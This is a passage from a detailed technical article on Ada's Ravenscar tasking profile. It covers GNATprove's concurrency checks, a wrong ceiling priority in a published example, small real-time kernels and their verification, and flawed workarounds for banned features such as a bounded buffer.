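| Atomic variable, copied, increased and written back | No | Two tasks both read 7 and both write 8, so one account goes uncounted |
| Protected object with separate operations to read and to add one | No | Two tasks both read 99, find room for one more, and raise the count to 101 |
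| Protected entry that adds one, with a barrier that closes at 100 | No | Under Ravenscar, only one task may call the entry |

GNATprove accepts the second and third versions, although both can give wrong results. Each access to the data is safe on its own, but the results are only reliable if no other task can change the data between two of these accesses. GNATprove cannot infer this requirement from the code.

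AdaCore recommend the fourth version. It solves the counting problem, but it does not suit the four-task bank under Ravenscar. Once the count reaches 100, the first caller waits and the second gets `Program_Error`, and GNATprove would object to the four callers beforehand. A Ravenscar program can put the test and the addition in one protected procedure instead:

```ada
procedure Add_If_Room (Added : out Boolean) is
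begin
   Added := Count < Max_Accounts;
   if Added then
      Count := Count + 1;
   end if;
end Add_If_Room;
```

No task waits in this procedure, so any number of tasks may call it. If the bank is full, the caller gets `False`, and its code must determine what to do next.

### Waits, ceilings and tasks that end

For each entry, SPARK's flow analysis lists the tasks that could call it. Under Ravenscar, the list may contain only one task. This check is stricter than the profile itself, which forbids only a second waiting caller. A program designed so that two tasks call the entry at different times can therefore obey Ravenscar and still fail the SPARK check. Burns and colleagues suggest model checking for such cases.

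GNATprove checks for waits inside protected operations procedure by procedure. Suppose an operation of the journal calls `Save`, which calls `Write_Block`, which contains a `delay until`. The delay is not visible in the journal's own code. GNATprove marks `Write_Block` as potentially blocking, then `Save`, and then reports the call inside the journal. It does this even if the delay is in a branch that the program never takes.

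Checking ceilings requires both flow analysis and proof. Flow analysis first finds which tasks and other protected objects may call each protected object. GNATprove then tries to prove that each caller's priority is no higher than the ceiling of the object it calls. When one protected object calls another, the caller's priority is the ceiling of the calling object.

Finally, GNATprove tries to show that no task can reach the end of its body. An exception can break out of even an infinite loop, so the proof depends on SPARK's ordinary sequential checks for errors such as division by zero, numeric overflow and out-of-range array indexes.

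All these results depend on the tool having seen the whole program. AdaCore's *Concurrency and Ravenscar Profile* warns that GNATprove analyses tasks only in the source file being analysed and the units it refers to, directly or indirectly. If a library declares two tasks in unrelated files, the tool can miss a conflict between them. AdaCore's remedy is to add a dummy main program that refers to every package in the library. An engineer also has to do some checks by hand. For example, GNATprove warns for each interrupt handler that the system may already have reserved the interrupt, which the engineer has to look up for the hardware and run-time system in use.

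### The wrong ceiling in the guide's own program

The 2017 guide by Burns and colleagues ends with an example program with four tasks. `Regular_Producer` does a fixed amount of work every second and passes any excess to `On_Call_Producer`. When an external interrupt arrives, `External_Event_Server` records the time in a protected object, `Activation_Log`. From time to time, `Regular_Producer` wakes `Activation_Log_Reader`, which reads the latest record.

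The guide's table of priorities gives `Activation_Log` a ceiling of 13. The code has a different number:

```ada
Activation_Log_Priority : constant System.Priority := 3;
```

That would be high enough for `Activation_Log_Reader`, which has priority 3. But `External_Event_Server` has priority 11.

The printed listing needs a few unrelated syntax repairs, such as removing a stray `is` from the declaration of `Request_Buffer`. After those, the program compiles. The number 3 is a valid priority, and Ravenscar does not require the compiler to compare an object's ceiling with the priorities of its callers. The error appears when the first interrupt arrives:

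1. The interrupt handler opens the barrier on which `External_Event_Server` is waiting.
2. The task wakes and calls `Activation_Log.Write` at priority 11.
3. The run-time system compares 11 with the ceiling of 3 and raises `Program_Error`. `Write` does not run.
4. The exception takes the task out of its endless loop to a handler at the end of its body. The handler prints "Something has gone wrong here" with some details, and the task ends.

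What happens to the ended task depends on the vendor, but the other three tasks can carry on. Later interrupts open the barrier again, but no task is waiting there. `Activation_Log_Reader` still wakes on schedule, reads an empty log, and prints its usual completion message. The only sign of trouble is one line among the routine output, and a test that never triggered the interrupt would not produce that line.

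GNATprove would find the error without running the program. These are the calls it would have to check:

| Caller | Priority | Protected object | Ceiling in the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Regular_Producer` | 7 | `Request_Buffer` | 9 | Passes |
| `On_Call_Producer` | 5 | `Request_Buffer` | 9 | Passes |
| `External_Event_Server` | 11 | `Event_Queue` | Highest interrupt priority | Passes |
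| `Activation_Log_Reader` | 3 | `Activation_Log` | 3 | Passes |
| `External_Event_Server` | 11 | `Activation_Log` | 3 | Fails |

AdaCore's *Messages reported by Proof* lists this check as "ceiling priority protocol". Changing the constant to 13 makes all five calls pass. Changing it to 11 would also work, and the blocking times would be the same because no task has a priority of 12 or 13.

The programmer would have to change other parts of the program before GNATprove could analyse all of it. Several of the program's functions, including the one that puts a request in `Request_Buffer`, change data as well as returning a result, and AdaCore's *Messages reported by Flow Analysis* lists functions with side effects as an error. The time stored in `Activation_Log` also has no initial value. Programmers who do not want to convert their code can still make the ceiling comparison by hand or with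 a simpler tool. Burns and colleagues explain that the comparison requires fixed priorities and calls that name their protected object directly, because a call through a pointer could reach a different object each time.

Leaving the ceiling out would have been safer here, because Ada would then have given `Activation_Log` the highest ordinary priority and every call would have passed the ceiling check. AdaCore make the same point about a traffic-light program in which all the priorities are defaults. In a larger program, though, a ceiling that high could delay urgent tasks that never use the object.

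### Checking the order of events

SPARK's tasking checks do not cover timing. GNATprove treats a `delay until` statement only as a read of the clock. It does not calculate execution times, minimum gaps between events or response times, so a program can pass every SPARK check and still miss its deadlines.

The checks also don't show that tasks wake one another in the right order. In an example from AdaCore, two tasks, `T1` and `T2`, are meant to take turns in a region of code that only one may enter at a time. `T1` waits on the suspension object `Semaphore1`, enters the region, sets `Semaphore2` to true and starts again. `T2` does the same with the two semaphores exchanged. GNATprove confirms that only one task waits on each semaphore. But both semaphores start false, so neither task ever enters the region unless some other code sets one of them. This is the same fault as in the station program,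 and a model checker would find it in the same way.

Suppose the programmer corrects the program by setting `Semaphore1` to true at start-up. Each task can be in three places: waiting, in the region, or about to signal. With two tasks and two flags, there are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 conceivable states, but the program can reach only six:

| State | `T1` | `T2` | Flag that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waiting | Waiting | `Semaphore1` |
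| 2 | In the region | Waiting | None |
| 3 | About to signal | Waiting | None |
| 4 | Waiting | Waiting | `Semaphore2` |
| 5 | Waiting | In the region | None |
| 6 | Waiting | About to signal | None |

After state 6 the program returns to state 1. The two tasks are never in the region together, and neither waits forever as long as the other always leaves the region. The states also show that `T1` can never enter twice in a row, which the programmer may not want. If `T2` gets stuck, `T1` soon stops too.

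### End-to-end deadlines

Response-time analysis gives a limit for each task, but a requirement often covers a chain of tasks. In the guide's program, an engineer might want to know the longest possible time between an interrupt and `Activation_Log_Reader` finishing reading its record. The log holds only the latest record, so the task must read it before the next interrupt overwrites it.

Burns and colleagues describe how to model such a chain. Each task becomes an automaton, a set of states with timed steps between them, and each protected object becomes a shared variable. The engineer can assume that every task meets its own deadline, confirm this separately with response-time analysis, and use the model checker to look for the longest path through the chain.

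This chain is short enough to work out by hand, once the ceiling is correct. `External_Event_Server` has a deadline of 100 ms. `Regular_Producer` starts every 1,000 ms, has a deadline of 500 ms, and wakes the reader at least once in every three runs. The reader then has 1,000 ms to finish. The longest delay occurs when the record just misses one reading and the next comes as late as possible:

| Time (ms) | Event |
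|---|---|
| 0 | The interrupt arrives |
| 100 | `Regular_Producer` starts and wakes the reader at once, and the reader finds no new record |
| Just after 100 | `External_Event_Server` writes the record |
| 3,100 | `Regular_Producer` starts the run in which it will next wake the reader |
| 3,600 | It wakes the reader, just within its deadline |
| 4,600 | The reader reads the record, just within its own deadline |

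The limit is therefore 4.6 seconds. In the guide's table, interrupts are at least 5 seconds apart, so the reader gets every record before the next one replaces it.

The model has to include the shortest times as well as the longest. If it assumed that every task finished exactly at its deadline, the readings would be exactly 3 seconds apart and the answer would be 3.1 seconds, which is too low. The longest delay comes from combining an early reading with a late one.

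On a single processor, the 4.6-second limit is slightly pessimistic. The reader has a lower priority than `External_Event_Server`, so it could not have checked the log at 100 ms while the server was still waiting to run. A model that included the scheduler would exclude that case and lower the limit to about 4.5 seconds, but the model checker would have more states to search.

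## Small run-time systems, their verification and their use

Response-time analysis and SPARK both rely on the run-time system working correctly. If that system put a preempted task at the wrong end of a queue, two tasks could be inside the same protected object at once, and the fault would not be visible in the program's source code. Ravenscar cannot prevent such errors, but it allows a much smaller run-time system, which is easier to test and verify.

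### What disappears

A run-time system for full Ada contains code for every tasking feature, and some of this code slows even programs that don't use the feature. AdaCore's *The Predefined Profiles*, a chapter of its manual for high-integrity systems, gives abort as an example. An abort must not interrupt an operation on shared data, so the run-time system has to track when tasks enter and leave such operations, even if the program never aborts anything.

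Ruiz, in *Mission-Critical On-Board Software Using the Ada 95 Ravenscar Profile*, describes how AdaCore simplified its run-time system for a spacecraft processor, the ERC32, around 2005. These are the main savings:

| Feature of full Ada | What the run-time system has to do | Under Ravenscar |
|---|---|---|
| Creating tasks at any time | Find memory for each new stack and task record | The compiler creates them all as global data |
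| Tasks inside procedures | Make the procedure wait for its tasks, then clean up after them | Nothing |
| Aborts and entry calls with a time limit | Remove a task from whatever queue it is waiting in | Nothing, because no task can cancel a wait |
| Several entries, long queues and requeue | Put callers in order, choose between open entries, move callers | Remember at most one waiting task |
| Changing priorities | Move tasks between queues whenever the program asks | Adjust priorities only for protected objects |

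Because the stacks are global data, the linker can reject a program that needs more memory than the computer has.

### What remains

A Ravenscar run-time system still has to manage ready tasks, delayed tasks, protected objects and interrupts. Vardanega and colleagues divide this work into about ten basic operations.

The ready queue holds tasks that can run, in order of priority. The delay queue holds tasks waiting for a particular time, earliest first. When `Reader` executes `delay until Next`, the run-time system puts it in the delay queue. If `Reader` is now first in that queue, the system also sets a hardware timer for its wake-up time. When the timer interrupts, the system moves `Reader` to the ready queue and runs the highest-priority task there. Inserting a task in the delay queue takes longer when more tasks are waiting, but Ravenscar fixes the number of tasks, so this time is bounded.

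With ceiling locking on a single processor, entering or leaving a protected object takes only a change of priority.

Entries are also simpler. In a common implementation of full Ada, when `Alarm` opened the barrier of `Door`, the run-time system would switch to `Door_Response`, which would test the barrier again and run the entry body. Under Ravenscar, the epilogue of `Alarm` can run the entry body and then put `Door_Response` in the ready queue. Vardanega and colleagues point out that this saves a task switch.

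The ERC32's timers have only 32 bits, so at 20 MHz they restart from zero every 215 seconds, but Ada requires the real-time clock to cover at least 50 years. AdaCore's run-time system therefore keeps another 32 bits in memory and uses an interrupt to update them each time the timer restarts. It combines the two halves to get the time.

A careless version of this code could read the upper half just before the timer restarted and the lower half just after, giving a time 215 seconds too early. If this happened while the run-time system was recording a door alarm, the program would calculate a `Next` that had already passed, and the `delay until` statement would not enforce the minimum gap. A test could find the fault only by reading the clock during a window of a few instructions that occurs once every 215 seconds.

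### Measurements on the ERC32

The European Space Agency (ESA) adopted the ERC32, a radiation-hardened processor, as its standard for spacecraft computers. It invested in two Ravenscar products for the processor: the Open Ravenscar Kernel (ORK) from the Technical University of Madrid, and Raven, a commercial system from Aonix. ESA also funded the AdaCore system that Ruiz describes.

de la Puente, Zamorano and colleagues, in *The Design and Implementation of the Open Ravenscar Kernel*, reported in 2001 that ORK occupied 8 KB, plus 4 KB for its table of interrupt handlers. However, the smallest complete program took about 95 KB. Most of that was code from the compiler's own library, much of which a Ravenscar program never used.

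Ruiz later compared ORK with AdaCore's system. The program sizes in this table leave out the stacks and the table of interrupt handlers.

| | ORK | AdaCore's system |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel code in Ada | About 1,500 lines | About 1,000 lines |
| Kernel code in assembly language | About 500 lines | Under 400 lines |
| Size of a simple tasking program | About 175 KB | About 10 KB |

Both systems support Ravenscar, so the profile does not explain the difference in program size. AdaCore removed duplicated code, changed the compiler to create the task records in advance, and left out many sequential features, such as passing exceptions from a procedure to its caller. A vendor has to redesign the library as well as the kernel to get a program this small.

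Vardanega and colleagues compared the speed of ORK with that of RTEMS, a general-purpose real-time operating system, in a version that supported full Ada tasking. They used the same version of the GNAT compiler for both and ran them on a simulated ERC32 at 14 MHz.

| Operation | ORK (cycles) | RTEMS (cycles) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before and after an interrupt handler | 1,028 | 6,829 | 6.6 |
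| Delay before the handler's first statement | 893 | 5,002 | 5.6 |
| Entering and leaving a protected object without an entry | 534 | 2,467 | 4.6 |
| Lateness after `delay until` | 2,835 | 7,840 | 2.8 |
| Extra lateness for each other task that wakes at the same time | 140 | 2,240 | 16 |
| Switching between tasks | 431 | 928 | 2.2 |

At 14 MHz, a switch under ORK takes about 31 microseconds. The extra lateness matters more when many tasks wake together. With ten other tasks, it is 0.1 ms under ORK but 1.6 ms under RTEMS, which is 16% of the 10 ms period of a task like `Reader`.

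Ravenscar is probably not the only reason for these differences. ORK sets its timer for the exact moment the next task should wake, whereas RTEMS used an interrupt every millisecond. A system for full Ada could also use ORK's method. Two of the three researchers, Zamorano and de la Puente, had helped to develop ORK.

De la Puente and colleagues had earlier measured 83 to 85 microseconds for a task switch at 10 MHz, also on a simulator. That is 830 to 850 cycles, about twice the later figure. The two measurements may not be comparable, because the time depends on how many registers the run-time system saves. The ERC32 divides most of its registers into eight overlapping groups, called windows, which procedure calls use in turn. ORK saves only the windows in use, which makes the average switch faster. The worst case is about the same as if ORK saved every window, so the faster average doesn't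 help an engineer show that deadlines are met.

ORK saved the floating-point registers at every switch. AdaCore's system instead disables the floating-point unit after each switch and saves the registers only if the next task or interrupt handler tries to use the unit. This improves the worst case for some tasks, because an engineer can leave the time for saving the registers out of the calculation for code that doesn't use floating-point arithmetic.

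Vardanega and colleagues did not measure Raven, so their figures cannot be used to compare that commercial system with ORK. All these measurements are about twenty years old. Newer ones exist for Jorvik, but the times depend heavily on the processor, so engineers still need figures for their own board and run-time system.

### Model checking a kernel

A run-time system this small is also practical to verify formally. *A Formal Model of a Ravenscar-Compliant Run-Time Kernel and Application Code* (Lundqvist and Asplund, 1999) models the operations that Ravenscar provides, along with a sample application, and verifies the application using UPPAAL, a model checker for timed systems. Because the model includes the kernel, the check covers delays and task switches as well as the application's own steps.

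Naeser's *A Real-Time Kernel for Ravenscar* describes a more detailed successor. It has separate automata for the ready queue, the delay queue and access to protected objects, with 12, 5 and 9 locations respectively (points from which an automaton can take its next step). UPPAAL has to search many more states than this, because each automaton also stores information about the tasks.

In Naeser's model, the ready queue is an array with the highest-priority task first. A newly released task starts at the end and moves forward past tasks of strictly lower priority, which produces the queue order that ceiling locking relies on. The model also supports several processors. With three processors, for example, the tasks in the first three positions run.

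Naeser and Furunäs, in *Evaluation of Delay Queues for a Ravenscar Hardware Kernel*, compared four designs for the delay queue, which they planned to build as circuits instead of software. Suppose it is time 5 and three tasks are waiting for times 10, 12 and 15:

| Design | Stored numbers | Work at each clock tick |
|---|---|---|
| Release times | 10, 12, 15 | Check whether the earliest time has come |
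| Counters | 5, 7, 10 | Subtract 1 from each counter in turn |
| Parallel counters | 5, 7, 10 | Subtract 1 from all counters at once |
| Gaps between releases | 5, 2, 3 | Subtract 1 from the first number |

The fourth design does little work at each tick but more when a task joins the queue. For example, if a new task is due to wake at time 13, the queue has to store 5, 2, 1 and 2. Naeser and Furunäs checked all four designs in UPPAAL, together with models of the rest of the kernel and of sample applications.

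Naeser and Furunäs then translated the models by hand into VHDL, a language for describing circuits. UPPAAL can treat a series of steps as indivisible, but VHDL has no equivalent, so they had to add signals with which one component acknowledges a request from another. They also ran the kernel's clock fast enough to finish the work before the next system tick. The UPPAAL results apply to the models, so a mistake in the translation could still make the circuit behave differently.

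In *The Ravenscar-compliant hardware run-time (Ravenhart) kernel*, Silbovitz (2004) built a hardware kernel from Lundqvist's earlier model. In tests, it behaved as expected and worked with Ada software. In *Component-Based Approach to Run-Time Kernel Specification and Verification*, Naeser and Lundqvist (2006) modelled a hardware kernel made of components that designers can copy to support larger systems.

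Each UPPAAL result holds only for the number of tasks in the model, and none verifies the code of ORK or AdaCore's run-time system. Naeser and Furunäs mention that other researchers tested ORK by deliberately introducing software faults, but such testing is not formal verification.

### Proving the source code

Verifying the code itself removes the gap between model and program. Moy and Dross (2022), in *Proving the Correctness of GNAT Light Runtime Library*, used SPARK to prove that 40 of the roughly 180 units in an AdaCore library for embedded systems have no run-time errors and do what their specifications require. The work also led to fixes for a few bugs, including a buffer overflow, according to an AdaCore blog post of the same title.

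However, Moy and Dross describe the library as mostly input and output, numerical functions, text handling and memory operations. Proofs of these units do not show that a scheduler chooses the right task or that a delay queue wakes tasks on time. Researchers have verified the code of a complete operating system kernel, seL4, but its proofs do not apply to an Ada run-time system.

### What certification shows

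Engineers usually rely on certification instead. Standards differ between industries, but AdaCore describes a common approach in which developers write requirements for the software, link each one to tests, and measure how much of the code the tests run.

A small run-time system makes certification cheaper. Ruiz explains in *Ada 2005 for High-Integrity Systems* that restrictions let the compiler leave out run-time code that the program does not need, so nobody has to certify it. For the ERC32, AdaCore used more than 1,200 tests from the standard Ada test suite and added its own. These tests ran every statement in the smaller of AdaCore's two Ravenscar run-time systems, which had fewer than 1,400 lines of Ada and about 400 of assembly language.

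Tests can run every statement without covering every situation. Any test that reads the clock would run all the statements in the careless version described above, but almost none would read it at the moment when the result is wrong. AdaCore also acknowledges that people found bugs in its run-time code despite the strict certification process. Certification is good evidence that developers tested their code thoroughly against its requirements, but does not prove that the code is free of faults.

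For bare processors, AdaCore offers a small and a full Ravenscar run-time system and advises against the full one for programs that need certification. In the small one, an exception cannot propagate from a procedure to its caller. It goes instead to a last-chance handler, which should stop the whole application. The wrong ceiling in the 2017 guide's example would then stop all four tasks at the first interrupt, instead of leaving three of them running without the event server. This makes the fault much easier to notice, but the train or spacecraft must be safe when its software stops.

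In the small system, a program can allocate memory with `new`, but freeing it has no effect, because AdaCore assumes that certified programs allocate memory only at start-up. A task that repeatedly allocated and freed a record would eventually run out of memory.

None of this shows how often Ravenscar systems fail in service. Ruiz and AdaCore report tests and code coverage but don't compare failure rates with those of other systems. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because teams that choose Ravenscar for critical software probably also spend more on reviews and testing.

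### Evidence of use

Vardanega and colleagues wrote in 2005 that ORK and Raven were "being industrially deployed", but they named no spacecraft or other product. ESA describes its investment in both systems, a study of execution times in an ORK application, and a set of benchmarks for comparing compilers and kernels. ESA's account confirms that the agency took Ravenscar seriously, but not that a particular satellite used it in flight.

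Moy and Dross write that AdaCore's library has been certified at the highest levels in several industries. This does not show that Ravenscar was used, since the functions Moy and Dross list are mostly unrelated to tasking. A satellite with an ERC32 processor and Ada software does not necessarily use Ravenscar, because the RTEMS measurements show that the same type of processor could also run full Ada tasking.

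## What the restrictions cost the programmer

A small run-time system leaves out code that some programs need, so programmers must write it themselves. Burns and colleagues devote four sections of their 2017 guide to such workarounds. They offer the workarounds for cases where only one part of a program needs them, and warn against rebuilding full Ada out of "programming tricks and conventions". Two of the guide's examples, a time limit and a buffer, can still go wrong even though they obey every Ravenscar rule.

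### A wait with a time limit

The cab device `Vigilance` waits up to thirty seconds for the driver's signal. If the signal comes through a protected object called `Driver`, full Ada needs one `select` statement:

```ada
select
   Driver.Wait;
   Timed_Out := False;
or
   delay until Limit;
   Timed_Out := True;
end select;
```

A Ravenscar task cannot cancel an entry call, so something else has to open the barrier when the time runs out. The guide uses an extra task and a second protected object. These are the main parts, with the names changed to suit the cab device:

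```ada
protected Driver is
   entry Wait (Timed_Out : out Boolean);
   procedure Awake_Signal;   --  ends the wait, Timed_Out is False
   procedure Time_Up;        --  if a task is waiting, ends the wait,
                             --  Timed_Out is True
private
   Open, Late : Boolean := False;
end Driver;

task body Timer is
   Limit : Time;
begin
   loop
      Timer_Control.Get (Limit);   --  waits until there is a limit
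      delay until Limit;
      Driver.Time_Up;
   end loop;
end Timer;

--  in Vigilance:
Timer_Control.Set (Clock + Seconds (30));
Driver.Wait (Timed_Out);
```

The guide's complete version takes about 60 lines. Burns and colleagues point out the expansion themselves, but they don't mention that nothing cancels the timer when the signal arrives in time:

| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | `Vigilance` sets a limit of 30 and waits; `Timer` sleeps until 30 |
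| 20 | The driver signals; `Vigilance` sets a new limit of 50 and waits again |
| 30 | `Timer` wakes, finds `Vigilance` waiting and ends the wait as timed out |

The train stops although the driver signalled ten seconds earlier. In programs whose limits vary, a timeout can also come too late or never. If `Timer` is asleep until an old limit of 1,000 ms, it cannot end a new wait at 150 ms. If `Timer` has the higher priority and the limit passes before `Vigilance` has joined the entry, `Time_Up` is called while no task is waiting, and `Vigilance` then waits with no limit.

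Rogers (2021), in *Task Suspension with a Timeout in Ravenscar/Jorvik*, describes a better technique that needs no extra task. The waiting task sets a timing event for the time limit and then waits on a suspension object. If the signal comes first, the signalling code cancels the timing event and wakes the task. If the time runs out first, the event's handler wakes it. By the time the task wakes, the timing event has either expired or been cancelled, so it cannot end a later wait.

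This device still does less than a timed entry call. It signals only that something happened, and the signal is lost if no task is waiting. That does little harm to `Vigilance`, which stops waiting only for an instant after each signal, but a task that had to count door alarms would miss some.

### Pools of tasks and divided objects

The guide has substitutes for most of the other banned features. Burns and colleagues offer the first four substitutes in this table only for programs that do not need static timing analysis.

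| Banned feature | Substitute | What the programmer has to take care of |
|---|---|---|
| Creating tasks | A pool of tasks that sleep until needed | Finding an idle task, and deciding what to do if there is none |
| Changing a task's priority | A separate task for each mode of operation | Waking only the task for the current mode |
| Changing an interrupt handler | One handler with a `case` statement | Keeping the mode variable correct |
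| Requeue | The entry returns a status, and the caller makes a second call | Making the second call every time |
| An entry call that gives up at once | Reading the flag or barrier first | Making sure no other task resets it before the call |

The radio program from the first section created a new `Reporter` task for each event. It could instead use a pool of four. Each reporter would wait on its own suspension object, and a protected object would record which reporters were idle. If all four were busy when an event arrived, the program would have to store the event or drop it, whereas the original program would create a fifth task.

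A pool also makes the timing analysis more pessimistic. Suppose events come at least a second apart, and any idle reporter may take the next one. An engineer who gives each of the four reporters a minimum gap of one second counts four reports per second, when there can be at most one.

The programmer sometimes has to split one protected object into several. In the guide's example, two tasks must start together once more than ten work items are outstanding, and only if both tasks are waiting. In full Ada they can queue on the same entry. Under Ravenscar each needs its own object, and the second object checks whether the first object's task is waiting before it releases either task. This workaround is sound partly because Ravenscar also prevents a task from cancelling its call, so the first task must still be waiting when the second object releases its own.

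Requeue is harder to replace. AdaCore's *On the Benefits of Families ... (Entry Families)* (2021) describes code that the company supplied to a customer, in which a task waits for any of several conditions, such as a hatch opening or a cable detaching. Each caller passes its own list of conditions, but a barrier cannot refer to a caller's parameters, so the entry accepts every caller, checks the list, and requeues the caller if none of the conditions holds. Neither Ravenscar nor Jorvik allows requeue, so the application has to keep its own record of which task is waiting for which conditions.

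### The guide's faulty buffer

Since the radio sends one report at a time, a single reporter with a buffer of pending reports would be simpler than a pool of reporters. In the usual design, the producer waits if the buffer is full and the consumer waits if it is empty. This requires two entries, but Ravenscar allows only one per protected object.

The guide's Example 12 solves this with one protected object, `Buff`, which holds the items, and two suspension objects, `Non_Empty` and `Non_Full`. The consumer's side looks like this, slightly adapted:

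```ada
procedure Extract_Item (Item : out Report) is
   OK : Boolean;
begin
   Buff.Extract (Item, OK);           --  OK is False if the buffer is empty
   if not OK then
      Suspend_Until_True (Non_Empty);
      Buff.Extract (Item, OK);        --  "OK must be true"
   end if;
   Set_True (Non_Full);
end Extract_Item;
```

Similarly, `Place_Item` tries to place an item. If the buffer is full, it waits for `Non_Full` and tries again. Finally, it sets `Non_Empty`. The comment in quotation marks comes from the guide and is wrong.

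The error lies in how long a flag stays true. Under the rules in the Annotated Ada Reference Manual's *Synchronous Task Control*, a suspension object becomes false again when a task passes `Suspend_Until_True`. A consumer that finds an item at the first attempt never makes that call, so the flag for that item stays true:

| Step | What happens | Items | `Non_Empty` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer places report A and sets `Non_Empty` | 1 | True |
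| 2 | The consumer takes A at the first attempt | 0 | True |
| 3 | The consumer calls again and finds the buffer empty | 0 | True |
| 4 | It passes `Suspend_Until_True` without waiting | 0 | False |
| 5 | The second attempt fails, but the procedure ignores `OK` and returns | 0 | False |

The consumer now has an `Item` that `Extract` never filled in. The variable may still contain report A, which the train would send twice, or it may contain a meaningless value.

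The producer can lose an item in the same way. Suppose the buffer has room for one report. In step 2 the consumer also set `Non_Full`, although the producer was not waiting. If the producer runs next instead of the consumer:

1. It places report B at the first attempt, and the buffer is full.
2. It tries to place report C and fails.
3. It passes `Non_Full` without waiting, because the flag is still true.
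4. It fails again, ignores the result and returns. Report C is gone.

A larger buffer only postpones this until the producer next finds it full.

Testing can easily miss the fault. If the consumer has the higher priority and is always waiting when an item arrives, it uses up each flag immediately and the buffer works. The fault occurs when an item arrives while the consumer is doing other work, because the consumer later takes that item without using up its flag.

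The smallest repair is to replace the `if` with a loop that tries again until `OK` is true. A leftover flag then causes an extra attempt or two, and the engineer has to include those attempts in the task's execution time.

### Criticism and attempted repairs

The example was in print by 2004, and readers discussed it in an online Ada group in 2007. One reader, Jeffrey Carter, thought it was incorrect because it waited inside a protected operation. Nicollin (2007) correctly replied in *Ravenscar and run-time program parameters* that both waits were in ordinary procedures.

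Sobczak (2007), in *Ravenscar and run-time program parameters*, called the example "kind of cheating". He argued that Ravenscar excludes objects with two entries because they are hard to analyse, but that this code does the same job and is harder to analyse, since it tries an action, checks the result and may try again. He also noticed that the code never reads the second value of `OK`. This hides the failure, which Sobczak did not describe. The 2017 guide still printed the example with the second result ignored.

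The next day, Sobczak (2007), in *Ravenscar-compliant bounded buffer*, proposed a version for a single item. It uses two semaphores, each a protected object with one entry, much like the `Resource` type in the first section. With the names changed:

```ada
procedure Put (Item : in Report) is
begin
   Free_To_Write.Acquire;       --  open at the start
   Storage := Item;
   Ready_To_Read.Release;
end Put;

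procedure Get (Item : out Report) is
begin
   Ready_To_Read.Acquire;       --  closed at the start
   Item := Storage;
   Free_To_Write.Release;
end Get;
```

Both tasks now wait before they act. Every `Get` closes `Ready_To_Read`, whether or not it had to wait, so no permission is left over for the next call.

This repair is correct for one producer and one consumer. SPARK would still report a possible data race on `Storage` because it is an ordinary variable, even though the semaphores stop the two tasks from accessing it at the same time. A buffer for several items would need semaphores that count free places and stored items, plus a third protected object to hold the items.

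In the discussion of Sobczak's proposal, Dmitry Kazakov suggested a different design, with a retry loop and a single entry on which either task waits until the buffer is neither empty nor full. Jean-Pierre Rosen observed that this design complied with Ravenscar only if there was exactly one producer and one consumer. Even then, it can fail if the consumer finds the buffer empty and the producer preempts the consumer just before it calls the entry. The producer fills the buffer and then waits on the entry. When the consumer resumes and calls the same entry, it gets `Program_Error` because the producer is already waiting there.

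Expert authors make similar mistakes. Burns and Wellings (2016), in *Synchronous Task Control and Synchronous Barriers*, reported that engineers found the ban on synchronous barriers "painful", and showed how to build one from a protected object and an array of suspension objects. The protected object counts arrivals and assigns each task a flag to wait on. The last task to arrive sets all the flags and resets the count. With three tasks, A, B and C, this can go wrong if the program uses the barrier repeatedly:

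1. A arrives first and gets the first flag, but a more urgent task preempts it before it waits.
2. B arrives, gets the second flag and waits.
3. C arrives last, sets both flags and continues.
4. C returns to the barrier before A has run. As the first arrival of the new round it also gets the first flag, which is still true, and passes straight through.
5. A resumes and waits on the first flag, which is now false.

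Task C has gone through twice, and task A is stuck at a barrier that should have let it pass. The test program printed with the code sends each task through only once, so it cannot expose this bug.

### Complexity moves into the application

In all three designs, a task checks a condition in one step and waits in another, and a different task can run in between. A protected entry in full Ada avoids this gap because the run-time system tests the barrier and runs the entry body in a single protected operation. When a programmer replaces the entry with a procedure and a flag, the application has to handle every possible order of events.

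In AdaCore's introduction to Jorvik, Pat Rogers writes that programmers can replace the missing features with extra application code, but they then write by hand what the run-time library would have provided in a general form. He says the complexity has "moved" from the library to the application, and at some point this becomes a reason not to use the profile.

Moving complexity from the run-time system into the program spares programs that don't need the extra code, because a workaround burdens only the program that contains it. But a vendor writes and tests the run-time library once for many customers, while each project may write its own buffer and test it only with its own tasks. Duff (2007) saw the same trade-off in *Ravenscar-compliant bounded buffer* and said it was not clear to him where to draw the line.

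Workarounds can also weaken the timing analysis. The guide's comments mark each wait in the buffer as a separate activation event, so a periodic producer that calls `Place_Item` may wait a second time partway through its work. The response-time calculation must then allow for a second blocking and for release jitter.

### Should such a program use Ravenscar at all?

A common reply is that a program that needs these features should use something else. Duff called Ravenscar "a free choice" and added that anyone who really needs several tasks on an entry queue probably does not want the profile. Rogers quotes a maxim that an application that cannot reasonably be expressed in the subset "isn't a Ravenscar application".

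The reply is often right, because many programs that seem to need a workaround only need a different design. Instead of `Vigilance` waiting with a time limit, each signal from the driver can set a timing event for thirty seconds ahead, replacing the previous one. If no new signal arrives in that time, the event's handler wakes the brake task. This design needs neither the `Vigilance` task nor the timer.

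The buffer can lose one of its waits too. A task that reads a sensor every 10 ms cannot afford to wait for space, since it would miss its own deadline. It is better for `Place` to return `False` when the buffer is full and let the producer decide which data to drop. Only the consumer then has to wait, and one entry is enough:

```ada
entry Extract (Item : out Report) when Not_Empty is
begin
   Item := Store (First);
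   First := First mod Capacity + 1;
   Count := Count - 1;
   Not_Empty := Count > 0;
end Extract;
```

The same operation takes the item and updates the flag, so the flag cannot be out of date.

A project is less free to drop the profile when it needs it for other reasons. SPARK's tasking checks require Ravenscar or Jorvik, and a certified run-time system may not support anything beyond the profile. The profile also applies to the whole program, so a team with one awkward requirement cannot switch it off for a single package. Moving to full Ada means giving up the small run-time system for every task, so one carefully checked workaround may be the better option.

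Programmers also can't easily tell when a program has reached the limit. Rogers admits that it is hard to define what an application "genuinely requires", and the compiler gives no warning because each workaround is legal. GNATprove would help somewhat with the buffer by reporting that `Extract` can return without setting `Item`. But a programmer could silence that message with a default value, and the consumer would then receive the default instead of a report. A model checker would be more useful, because a buffer with room for one item has few enough states to search completely. It would find the five steps that lead to the first failure.

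In *A New Profile Based on Ravenscar* (2017), AdaCore developers Rogers, Ruiz and colleagues accepted that a restrictive subset inevitably loses expressive power. They proposed restoring some of it for programs that need timing analysis but not the strictest certification. Their profile, which later became Jorvik, lets a programmer write a buffer as one protected object with two entries.

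## Jorvik, the relaxed profile

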